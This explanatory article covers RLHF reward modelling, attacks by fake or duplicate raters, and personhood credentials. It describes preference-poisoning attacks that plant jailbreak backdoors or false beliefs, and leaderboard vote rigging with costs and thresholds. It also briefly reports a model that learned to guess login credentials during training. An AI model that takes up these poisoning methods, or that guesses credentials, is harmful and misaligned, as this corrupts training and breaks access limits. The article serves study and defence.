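# Training AI on approval from verified human raters

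## How does human approval become a reward for an AI?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to produce outputs that people rate highly. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In RLHF, developers show raters the system's outputs, record which ones the raters prefer, and turn those preferences into the reward. A rater is anyone whose comparisons or scores developers use for training, such as a contractor who compares outputs or, where the product feeds its ratings into training, a chatbot user who presses thumbs-up. Human approval here means the preference a rater records, which may not match what is good for the rater or for anyone else.

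Raters' preferences steer the system, so it matters who the raters are. A developer could ask for evidence that each rater is a real and distinct person before counting their ratings. How much that would help depends on how the ratings are processed and used to train the model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) grew out of the difficulty of writing reward functions by hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this difficulty with a household robot and a car in busy traffic, and collects cases where a plausible-looking reward went wrong. Some game-playing agents quit early to avoid losing points, while others exploited flaws in a simulator to raise their score. In 2011 two groups independently proposed inferring the objective from people's comparisons between behaviours, and modern RLHF descends from that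 work. The case for learning the reward from people is even stronger for language models, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert's short textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the core intuition that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

### From a choice to a number

Developers start with a language model that already follows instructions fairly well, usually because they have trained it on examples of good answers. They give it a prompt and sample two answers, which differ because the model picks each word partly at random. Ideally, both answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models write differently and ratings of one model's answers don't fully carry over to another. Developers therefore collect new ratings repeatedly as the model changes. Meta collected ratings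 for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

The rater then picks an answer. The form often offers finer options, such as a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale, which does not allow a tie. Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the response to a plain choice before the next step. The choice is purely relative, so a comparison between two wrong answers is still informative if one is less wrong.

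Next comes the reward model, a second neural network that developers train on the raters' choices to predict how well people would rate a new output. It takes in a prompt and an answer and gives out one number. The link between choices and numbers is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of the two answers. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

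The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. It equals one half when the rewards are equal and climbs towards 1 as A pulls ahead. Turned round, the formula gives the gap that corresponds to any level of agreement:

r(A) − r(B) = ln( P / (1 − P) )

Suppose 70% of raters prefer response A to response B. The gap between the two rewards is then ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If 50% preferred A, the gap would be 0, and if 90% did, it would be about 2.2. Only the gap has meaning, so rewards of 5.85 and 5 fit the data exactly as well as 0.85 and 0.

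Training finds these numbers by minimising a penalty. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. With a 70–30 split, a gap of 0 gives an average penalty of 0.693 per comparison. A gap of 2 gives a higher average, 0.727, because the model then assigns a low probability to B, which three in ten raters chose. A gap of 0.85 gives the lowest possible average, 0.611.

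The gap measures how many raters agreed, not how strongly they felt. It is 0.85 whether the seventy people who chose A barely preferred it or found B appalling.

A real dataset usually has many pairs of answers with one or a few labels each, and seldom has a hundred raters on one pair. The reward model pools these labels because comparisons of similar answers adjust the same parameters. Pooling lets the model score answers that no person has seen, but it also means that a bad batch of ratings on some prompts can affect scores on others.

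### Training against the reward model

Once the reward model is trained, the raters' work is done for that round. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model can score far more answers than people could read.

The reward model is only a fit to a limited set of comparisons, though, and hard enough training against it will turn up answers that score well for reasons no rater would endorse, a problem known as overoptimisation. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The quantity that training pushes up is, for an answer y,

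r(y) − β · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Here π(y) is the probability the model in training assigns to the answer, π₀(y) is the probability its starting version assigned to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

The choice of β strongly affects how far training amplifies a majority among the raters. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely at the start and have the reward gap of 0.85 from before. The best trade-off between reward and drift multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales so that the total is 1. With β = 1, the trained model writes A and B in the ratio 7 to 3, just as the raters split. With β = 0.1, the ratio is (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1,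 so the model almost never writes B even though three raters in ten preferred it. Values well below 1 are common in practice. Because a modest majority can turn into near-uniform behaviour, a developer has good reason to care whether the majority was real.

### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University introduced in 2023, aims at the same trained model with no separate reward model. It uses the result from the last paragraph in reverse. If the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β), then the reward must be

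r(y) = β · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + a constant

and the constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. What remains is a prediction of the rater's choice in terms of the language model's own probabilities:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( β · ln( π(A) / π₀(A) ) − β · ln( π(B) / π₀(B) ) )

with σ for the logistic function. Developers can now fit the language model straight to the comparisons. Each one pushes the model to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one more than its starting version did. There is no scoring of fresh answers and no reinforcement learning loop.

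Training directly on feedback was rare for a long time and revived with language models, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. They also point out that the two-stage version lets developers test a reward model in isolation and use it on material that nobody has rated. Testing the reward model matters for the integrity of ratings, because a developer can notice that it scores responses oddly before the language model has learned anything from it. DPO has no such intermediate stage, so developers have to check the comparisons beforehand or the finished model afterwards.

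### Paid comparisons and thumbs-up

Professional raters, usually supplied by outside vendors, produce the preference data for the most popular language models. Lambert describes a typical small contract as worth about $500,000 and lasting six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The lab and the vendor agree on long written instructions that cover corner cases and priorities. The early batches are partly for calibration, and the lab expects to discard more of them than of later ones.

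Some products occasionally show ordinary users two answers side by side and ask them to choose one. This gives the same kind of data as a paid comparison, though the answers are often so similar that the choice is mostly noise. More often, users see a single answer with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-up on a single answer comes with no rejected answer to compare it with, so the Bradley–Terry formula does not apply to it directly, and developers need methods that work on unpaired ratings, such as Kahneman–Tversky optimisation. Products differ in whether they use this feedback to train later models or only to help compare existing ones.

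Thumbs-up data comes from users who have no instructions and rate answers only when they feel like it. The user who rates an answer also wrote the prompt. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with asking whether the same person should do both. Someone who has just stated an opinion may reward the answer that agrees with it, and so train the model towards sycophancy, meaning flattery and over-agreement at the expense of truth. Paid projects can give the two roles to different people, though this is less convenient.

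Paid raters are also more accountable than users who click a thumbs-up, because they have a contract and a record of payments. A user needs only an account to give a thumbs-up, and one person can open many accounts where they are free.

### How much of the reward is human in 2026?

Developers now use two other sources of reward alongside human ratings. One is automatic checking. In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final answer with the known solution and reward a match. A program can also check whether a response follows some kinds of instructions, such as Lambert's example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer can generate one poem with the constraint in the prompt and one without it, then label the poem that meets the constraint as the preferred answer, without a human rater.

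The other source is a rating by another AI. A developer gives a language model the prompt, two answers and a written standard, and asks which answer meets the standard better. The model's choice replaces the human rater's, and the rest of the process is unchanged. Anthropic popularized the technique in 2022 as Constitutional AI, which used a list of principles as the standard. AI feedback is cheap and quick, and Lambert observes that many teams new to RLHF use either it or a ready-made reward model instead of any human data. AI feedback removes the rater who might be an impostor, but it still depends on people, because somebody wrote the standard and the judging model has often learned from earlier human ratings.

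Laboratories disclose little about how they mix these sources. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out in September, reports that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also states that post-training (the stages after learning from bulk text) aims for behaviour in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the values it wants the model to have. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next version's system card, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in the section on training.

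Google's description is about as brief. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a July disclosure on the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists human-preference data, instruction data and reinforcement learning data among the post-training material. Google also trains on users' chats with its Gemini apps. It had already combined human and checkable rewards in an earlier reasoning model, whose *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists human preference data alongside reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving.

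OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) does not mention preference ratings. The listed sources include interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex (subject to users' opt-outs), synthetic data from OpenAI's own models, and data that the company, its vendors and experienced professionals created for training. Ratings could be among the product interactions or the vendors' work, but the wording is too general to tell. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same model attributes part of an improvement in alignment to "our grading during reinforcement learning", but does not specify whether people, programs or other models do the grading.

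Anthropic and Google both say they currently use human preferences in training, but none of the three companies gives a proportion. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. The documents support the claim that human ratings are still in use, but not any claim about how much of a model's behaviour those ratings determine.

Verifying raters can improve only the part of the reward that comes from raters, and the other parts can also fail. Anthropic reports that during the training of Mythos 5.1, some practice environments for computer use inadvertently rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and the model began guessing them in other computer-use environments too. Checking the raters would not have caught this fault. Anthropic removed the affected environments from later training runs.

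### Five questions about a rating

Where a human rating does enter, the Bradley–Terry fit takes in the two answers and the choice, and nothing about who chose. Whatever a developer wants to be true of the rater, the developer has to secure by other means. There are five separate things to ask:

1. Is the rater human?
2. Is each person counted once?
3. Is the verified person the one who is rating?
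4. Is the rating that person's own judgement?
5. Does approval reflect what people value?

A program can choose A or B as easily as a person can. Machine ratings have some value, and developers who use AI feedback choose them on purpose. But they do harm when they are labeled as human ratings, because the developer then mistakes them for evidence about people.

Proof that a human controls an account does not show how many accounts that human has. In a Sybil attack, an attacker gains undue influence over a system by controlling many accounts that pose as different people. In the earlier example, 70 raters out of 100 preferred A. If one of the 30 who preferred B opens 40 more accounts and chooses B with each, the count becomes 70 to 70 and the reward gap falls from 0.85 to zero, even though a human made every choice. Personhood credentials address both non-human raters and double counting,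 because they prove that the holder is a person and each issuer gives a person at most one.

Many such checks happen only once, at registration. Afterwards the account holder can sell the login, lend it to a relative or rent it to a firm that operates hundreds of accounts. The register still correctly shows that a different person signed up for each account, even if someone else now uses it. Somebody who buys accounts from forty different people has the same forty extra votes as the Sybil attacker.

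Even if a camera confirms the rater's identity at the moment of rating, the rating may not reflect that person's own judgment. The rater may paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its choice, so the developer is again paying for human ratings but getting machine ones. Other raters may click at random to finish the batch quickly, or choose the answer somebody has paid them to choose.

An honest and attentive rater can also approve of the wrong thing. Lambert lists several biases that preference data pass on to models, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting, strong openings regardless of what follows, and agreement with one's own stated beliefs. Kaufmann and colleagues also report a concern from the debate over RLHF that a system may learn to exploit errors in human judgement. Averaging over many people does not remove a bias that most of them share, so recruiting more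 verified raters would only measure it more precisely. Developers can detect excess length and formatting fairly easily and correct for them in training. Sycophancy is harder to correct because it comes from the raters themselves, and rating instructions often don't cover it.

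## What can fake or duplicate raters do to a trained model?

Suppose 100 genuine raters compare outputs A and B and split 60 to 40 for A. The Bradley–Terry reward gap between A and B is ln(60/40), or about +0.41. An attacker then opens 30 fake accounts and votes for B with each. The count is now 60 to 70 and the gap is ln(60/70), or about −0.15, so B gets the higher reward even though most genuine raters preferred A. Twenty fake votes would have made the gap zero, and any more would have reversed it.

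Training can magnify the change. If both outputs start out equally likely and the drift penalty β is 0.1, a model trained on the honest votes writes A about 58 times as often as B, while one trained on the corrupted votes writes B almost five times as often as A.

To reverse a preference, an attacker needs more fake votes than the honest margin of victory, so fake raters are most dangerous where honest raters are closely divided. If honest raters split 51 to 49, three fake votes are enough, while a 90–10 split takes 81.

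When accounts are free, the attacker can cast 21 votes in a few minutes. If the developer accepts one account per person and one vote per account on each pair, the attacker needs 21 credentials, which would cost $210 at an invented price of $10 each. With 10,000 honest raters and the same 60–40 split, the attacker would need 2,001 credentials, at a cost of about $20,000. Verification therefore makes the attack cost money but doesn't prevent it, and the price depends partly on the market for verified accounts.

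*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study by researchers at Google and four universities, gives a more general formula:

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ · c(account) + N · c(action) + c(setup)

N is the number of actions the attack needs, m is the number that one account can perform before the platform blocks or notices it, and the brackets mean rounding up. The other terms are the price of an account, the price of each action (such as paying someone to solve a CAPTCHA) and the price of any one-off preparation. Proof of personhood raises the price of an account but doesn't change m, so an attacker with a single genuine credential can still rate thousands of outputs if the platform allows it. Because a reward model pools similar comparisons, many ratings on related prompts can add up even if nobody votes twice on the same pair. To prevent one person from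 having the influence of many, a developer has to limit the ratings per account as well as the accounts per person.

### How much bad data does it take?

The worked case covers a single pair of outputs, so it doesn't show how much of a dataset must be corrupted to change the trained model's behavior. Researchers have studied this by deliberately corrupting part of the training data, which is called poisoning, and measuring what the trained model does.

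In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) imagined a malicious rater who wants to plant a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests when a prompt contains a secret word, but behave safely otherwise. They used roughly 42,500 comparisons published by Anthropic, in which a single worker wrote each prompt and ranked the two answers for harmlessness. In a random share of these, they added the secret word to the prompt and swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

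Corrupting 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, reduced how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safer answer higher on prompts with the secret word, from 73.3% of pairs to 42.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall, so a developer running standard tests would not have noticed the problem.

The language model trained against that reward was much harder to corrupt. The backdoor carried through to it only when about 5% of the comparisons, some 2,100, were bad. A 3% share was enough if the attacker concentrated on one harmful topic, and it had a weaker effect if the developer made two passes of reinforcement learning instead of one. Rando and Tramèr suspect that RLHF resists small attacks because it already has to cope with raters who often disagree. They think 5% is probably impractical for an attacker, but that depends on how the developer recruits raters. Supplying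 that much data might take a sizeable group acting together in a paid project with hundreds of workers, but one determined person could do it on a platform with free accounts and no limits. The experiment made things easier for the attacker by assuming that nobody checked the labels and that both stages of training used the same prompts.

Later work has reported that less poisoned data can be enough. *SAFER* (2025), a study of the internal features of reward models, cites an experiment in which 0.5% of poisoned data planted a backdoor through DPO, a tenth of the share that Rando and Tramèr needed. Their attack lost most of its force between the reward model and the language model, and DPO has no separate reward model, which might explain the difference. But the two results come from different experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive. *SAFER* also cites attacks that flipped only 0.3%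 of the labels, carefully selected. Such attacks require seeing and altering other people's ratings, which a corrupt employee of a data vendor might manage but a fake rater could not.

The number of flipped labels known to be enough for an attack may keep falling. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a method that starts with a poisoned dataset and searches for another that produces the same reward function with fewer flipped labels. Developers therefore can't assume they are safe below a published threshold, which only shows that an attack can work at that level. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out a difficulty for attackers, though: a preference label is only a choice between two options, and flipping it affects the trained model less directly and less predictably than altering a numerical reward would.

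Attackers can also use poisoning for less dramatic goals than a jailbreak. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a 2024 attack called RankPoison, in which flipped labels taught a model to write unusually long answers whenever a prompt began with a trigger word.

### Can one user plant a false belief?

The attacks described so far require someone inside the rating process. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked what an ordinary chatbot user could do with only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes. Such a user can't write the model's answers, but can word questions so that the model sometimes states a falsehood, then vote the falsehood up and the truth down.

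Most of their tests used Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and 2,000 training examples, of which 200 came from the attacker and the rest from an ordinary feedback dataset. They trained with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, the method for unpaired ratings. One of the attacker's falsehoods was that an invented animal called a "wag" exists. Given the true and false statements side by side, the model chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and up to 65% afterwards. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

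Multiple-choice questions make the attack look stronger than it would be in conversation. When the researchers asked the model what a wag was, it reverted to what it had learned before the attack, even when 40% of 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of the open-ended answers were false. An insecure coding habit was much easier to plant, and appeared in 60% of open-ended answers with the original 200 bad examples. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the model had already learned the insecure pattern and training only had to make it more likely, whereas the wag was new. Under DPO, the reported figures were far lower, at 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open-ended answers, although the researchers describe the effects as comparable. They could not test the safeguards of commercial systems.

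One genuine, verified user could carry out this attack by casting all 200 votes, so a limit of one account per person would not stop it. A limit on ratings per person would help. If a developer used at most five ratings from each person, the attacker would need 40 credentials.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether honest ratings dilute bad ones. Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, and the false financial news was still chosen 73% of the time. They concluded that the number of bad examples matters more than their share. Rando and Tramèr concluded the opposite, because two passes over data with 3% corruption planted a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback does little to counter the attacker's claim because most of it is about other subjects. This explanation also fits the worked case,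 where honest raters can counter the attack because they vote on the same pair. If it is right, a developer with millions of honest ratings could still be exposed on obscure topics that few people rate.

Attacks by fake or duplicate raters cannot reach the parts of training that use no ratings. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that when a program scores answers by fixed rules, an attacker has no preference labels to corrupt, provided the developer controls the rest of the process.

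### Rigging a public leaderboard

The most detailed evidence on fake votes comes from rankings of AI models. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, a user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names. It ranks the models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes. Under its May 2025 policy, LMArena could also give the developer of an unreleased model a sample of up to 20% of the votes from that model's test.

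*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found that a simple classifier based on word counts could recognise a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy for most models tested, even with the names hidden, a measure meant to stop people from voting for a favourite. The researchers then simulated attacks offline, using the site's historical votes. Lifting the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 rigged votes, and lifting the 129th-ranked model by four places took 381. Because the chosen model rarely came up, moving from fifth to first also took about 206,000 prompts.

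The researchers estimate that the main cost of attacking a system with no defences is $440, for building the classifier. But if each account could send only 100 prompts, the attacker would need 2,060 accounts. At invented prices of $1 and $20 per account, these would cost $2,060 and $41,200 respectively.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can waste fewer prompts by also rigging votes between two other models. The site calculates all the scores together, so these votes can change the chosen model's rank too. In a simulation built on about 1.7 million real votes, 20,000 rigged votes raised the chosen models by about ten places on average when the attacker used every comparison, and by about four when the attacker used only comparisons that included the chosen model.

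A small number of votes can matter because the top models in a ranking can be very close. Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first. They chose the most influential votes with hindsight, so the figure measures how fragile the ranking is, not how many votes an attacker would need. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert raters and carefully written prompts, were noticeably more robust.

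Arena has since grown to more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes, but that total offers less protection than it seems to, because Arena can list a new model after as few as 1,000 votes. People with no connection to an AI company can also have money at stake. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, a post by Castle, which sells bot detection, describes a betting market on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. The market pays out according to Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 31 December.

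### Has anyone done this for real?

In January 2025 the operators of Chatbot Arena said that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. Unconfirmed claims that people rigged it for betting profits have circulated online. There is even less evidence of manipulation of training data, because researchers corrupted the data themselves in every poisoning experiment described here. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which poisons the preference data behind image generators, calls an attacker's access to the rating workforce "a stated premise of our threat model, not a verifiable fact".

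A successful attack might go unnoticed, since the backdoored reward model scored normally on tests. Still, the well-documented faults in real preference data have ordinary causes. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* lists difficult questions, a shortage of experts and systematic differences between raters. Nobody has shown that attacks by fake raters are common. For now, the case for defending against them is that they are feasible and some people have a motive to carry them out.

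### Three kinds of defence

Limiting accounts per person works only if a second credential is hard to get and nobody uses someone else's. In 2025 LMArena named Sybil attacks as a concern and relied on rough substitutes for such a limit, including bot detection, a CAPTCHA service and a daily cap on votes from each internet address. An internet address is a poor stand-in for a person, since a whole office can share one and an attacker can rent thousands. LMArena also planned an optional login, but people may vote differently once they are no longer anonymous. And no limit on accounts stops an attacker from hiring real people to vote as instructed, or real raters from misreporting their views to steer a model.

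Detecting abnormal voting depends on honest users having broadly similar preferences that attackers depart from. In one version, the platform calculates how likely a typical user would be to cast an account's votes, and flags the account if fewer than 1% of simulated typical users look as unusual. Attackers can evade this by voting normally some of the time. When Min and colleagues had the attacker vote normally about 20% of the time, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the attacker kept more than 85% of the gain in rank. They also tried discarding individual votes that contradicted a model's past win rate, but their best attack strategies still gained six or seven places under the strictest filter. Tighter filters also risk excluding honest people with unusual tastes, who can look like attackers.

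Detection also gets weaker when an attacker spreads votes over many accounts, because each account then gives the platform little evidence to judge. This is a good reason to combine detection with proof of personhood, which limits how many accounts an attacker can get. With only a few accounts, the attacker has to cast many votes from each and becomes easier to spot.

Training methods that tolerate corrupted labels make no attempt to identify the attacker. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat bad labels as rare outliers. In effect, each comparison i gets its own adjustable offset, δᵢ, inside the Bradley–Terry formula:

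P(recorded choice) = σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δᵢ )

Training adds a penalty proportional to the size of each offset, so most offsets stay at zero. If a label strongly contradicts the other comparisons, adjusting its offset increases the training loss less than changing the rewards to fit it. This limits how much any one surprising label can affect the rewards.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true rewards as the dataset grows, under certain conditions. One is that the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset. For example, it could grow with the square root of the dataset's size, from 100 bad labels among 10,000 to 1,000 among a million. An attacker who kept control of 1% of the ratings as the dataset grew would have 10,000 among that million, and the guarantee would not apply.

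The method also works only if the bad labels look surprising. In the worked case, B has 70 votes and A has 60 once the 30 fake votes are counted, so a vote for B is slightly more expected than a vote for A. The offsets therefore don't correct for the fake votes, and B still gets the higher reward.

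## How can people prove they are one real person without saying who they are?

An online service has no direct way to count the people behind its accounts. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed how hard it is to tell whether two accounts belong to different parties when no trusted authority vouches for them. Douceur was writing about networks of cooperating computers, but the argument also applies to raters.

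Without an authority to vouch for them, two account holders can directly show that they are distinct only by doing something that one party could not do alone. For example, a service might send every account a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer a minute to solve, and accept only answers that arrive within that minute. Someone with one ordinary computer can then answer for only one account. Douceur proved that any such test has two weaknesses. Someone with 500 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as 500 participants, for example by renting 500 computers. The service must also test all the accounts at the same time, because otherwise one computer can pass the test for any number of accounts, one after another.

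Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under unrealistic assumptions such as near-equal resources for everyone. Computing power is a poor way to count people because some have thousands of times more of it than others. Each person has only one body, so most methods of proving personhood depend on a physical check at some point.

### Two requirements

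If a developer checked every rater's passport, it would know the name behind each opinion. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) describes a way to separate the identity check from its later use. It defines a personhood credential by two requirements: an issuer gives each person at most one, and the holder uses it under a different pseudonym at each service. The pseudonym is a code that stays the same whenever the person uses that service. It must be impossible to link to the person's codes elsewhere, even if the issuer and the services pool their records.

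The limit lets a service count people, and the pseudonym lets it recognise someone who returns, so it can cap that person's ratings or enforce a ban without learning their name. Because people can sell or lose their credentials, Adler and colleagues also want issuers to set expiry dates or repeat their checks.

Their case rests on their judgment that AI systems in 2024 could not pass as people offline or forge advanced cryptography. A credential therefore needs at least one physical step, which can have happened in the past. Some issuers accept a passport because its holder had to go through in-person steps to get it.

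### From a secret to a pseudonym

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes a simple design in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025). It uses a hash function, H, which turns any input into a short code. The same input always gives the same code, different inputs give different codes in practice, and if an input was chosen at random, nobody can feasibly work it out from its code.

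Suppose a rater called Ana wants a credential. Her phone picks a long random number, s, and keeps it secret. It sends the issuer only H(s), which cryptographers call a commitment. The issuer checks that Ana is a person who has not enrolled before, then adds H(s) to a public list. The issuer has to keep a record that Ana has enrolled, perhaps by storing her passport number. But Adler and colleagues point out that it doesn't have to record which entry is hers.

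Ana then signs up with a rating service, which we can call RateLab. Her phone computes the pseudonym

p = H(s, "RateLab")

and sends it with a proof that she knows a number s for which H(s) is on the issuer's list and H(s, "RateLab") equals p. RateLab checks the proof and opens an account for p.

If Ana tries to open a second account, her phone can produce only the same p, which RateLab already has on file. A made-up pseudonym would fail the proof, and so would a new secret, because its commitment is not on the list. She can't use a stranger's entry without knowing the stranger's secret. Her only remaining option is to get the issuer to enrol her twice. The cryptography guarantees one account per entry on the list, so limiting each person to one account depends on the issuer's check.

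At another service Ana's pseudonym is H(s, "OtherSite"), which looks unrelated to p. If the two services and the issuer pooled their records, they would have a list of commitments and two lists of pseudonyms, but they would need s to work out which ones belong together. So s has to be random, because if Ana's phone used a nine-digit passport number instead, there would be only a billion possibilities, and anyone could hash each one with the name "RateLab" until the result was p.

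Technical documents usually call such a pseudonym a nullifier, because it cancels the holder's right to register again. Designers of digital cash used similar codes to stop people from spending a coin twice. RateLab could instead allow three accounts per person by accepting H(s, "RateLab", n) for n = 1, 2 or 3, and it could not tell that the three accounts belonged to one person.

### How can a proof reveal nothing else?

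A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Claus Schnorr published one of the simplest in 1989. In his scheme, Ana has a secret number x and has published y = gˣ, where g is a fixed number and the arithmetic wraps round at a large prime, as hours wrap round at twelve. If the prime is large enough, nobody has a practical way to calculate x from y on an ordinary computer.

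To prove that she knows x, Ana picks a random number r and sends t = gʳ. The service replies with a random number c, the challenge. Ana answers with z = r + c·x, and the service checks that

gᶻ = t · yᶜ

To see the check work with small numbers, let g be 2, let the arithmetic wrap round at 23, and let Ana's secret be 7. Then y is 13, because 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. If Ana picks r = 4, she sends t = 16. If the challenge is 3, her answer is 4 + 3·7 = 25, which reduces to 3 because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic. The left side of the check is 2³ = 8. The right side is 16 · 13³ = 35,152, which also leaves a remainder of 8.

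An impostor who guessed the challenge in advance could prepare a t to suit it. But they couldn't answer a second challenge for the same t, because anyone who can answer two can subtract one answer from the other and calculate x. There are so many possible challenges that the chance of guessing the right one is negligible.

The exchange doesn't reveal x, because anyone could write a realistic record of it without knowing x. They could choose c and z first, then calculate the t that fits. The real exchange is convincing only because Ana had to commit to t before she saw c.

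Schnorr's method proves knowledge of the secret behind one known y, but Ana needs to hide which entry on the list is hers. Newer systems can prove almost any statement that a program could check. The program for her proof takes s as a private input and checks that the commitment is on the list and the pseudonym is correct. To keep this quick, Semaphore, an open-source protocol for anonymous group membership, arranges the list as a Merkle tree. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one code, the root, remains. For 10 million entries this takes 24 rounds, so Ana's phone has to prove only a chain of 24 hashes from her entry to the root. The proof also covers a message, such as a vote, so nobody can intercept the proof and attach it to a different message.

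Ana is anonymous only among the people on the list, so a short list gives her little protection. Other information can also identify her. Adler and colleagues caution that websites can often recognise a visitor's browser, and Buterin notes that 33 bits of information are enough to single out one person in the world. Word choice and posting times can supply many of those bits.

### The design of World ID

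World ID is the best-known system of this kind. It belongs to World, formerly Worldcoin, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. World ID's most demanding check is an iris scan by a device called the Orb. The previous version of World ID used Semaphore, according to The Block's *World open-sources ProveKit, a zero-knowledge identity proving toolkit* (2026). WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, part of an early white paper on the project, promised anonymity among everyone enrolled, "so long as the private key does not leak".

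Relying on one secret has two drawbacks. Anyone who obtains s can compute the holder's pseudonym at every service and find all their accounts, including old ones. And if the holder loses their phone, a replacement secret would produce new pseudonyms, which would let them register a second time at every service.

World released World ID 4.0 in April 2026. It replaced a credential tied to one device with an account that works on several devices and lets the holder change keys, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. The pseudonym therefore can't depend on a device's key, because the holder would then get a new pseudonym with each change of key. According to *world_id_primitives*, part of World ID's current code documentation, the nullifier is derived from the user, the service and the action, such as registering or casting a particular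 vote.

The new version also uses outside servers to help compute the nullifier without revealing it to them, a technique called an oblivious pseudorandom function (OPRF). The phone converts the user, service and action into a point P on an elliptic curve, where multiplying a point by a number is easy but finding that number from the result is infeasible with today's computers. The phone multiplies P by a random number r and sends the result to the servers, which multiply it by a secret number k and send it back. The phone then removes r to get k·P, from which it derives the nullifier. P stays hidden from the servers and k from the phone, but the same three inputs always give the same nullifier, so a service can still detect a second registration.

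No single server should hold k, because its operator could try every possible user until one produced a given nullifier. *Web2 Nullifiers using vOPRF* points out this danger for pseudonyms based on existing accounts, such as Google's. The usual remedy is to split k among several operators so that a minimum number of them must take part. IPTF, the Ethereum Foundation's task force on institutional privacy, says that under this arrangement a thief who has only the user's secret cannot reconstruct past pseudonyms. But if the inputs are guessable, privacy now depends on the operators not colluding.

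World ID also issues session nullifiers for recognising a returning user, but according to the documentation these do not guarantee uniqueness, which matters to a service that wants to count people. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) lists three levels of verification: the Orb, a selfie and a government document. Each service decides which level to require, so "Verified with World ID" can stand for very different amounts of evidence.

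### Irises, faces and the arithmetic of uniqueness

To catch people who enrol twice, a biometric issuer compares each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. The Orb, a device developed by the company Tools for Humanity, photographs a person's eyes and turns the iris pattern into a numerical code. WorldDAO's white paper *Biometric Uniqueness Service* explains that a server then checks this code against all the earlier ones. Tools for Humanity ran the server at the time, an arrangement the paper described as temporary.

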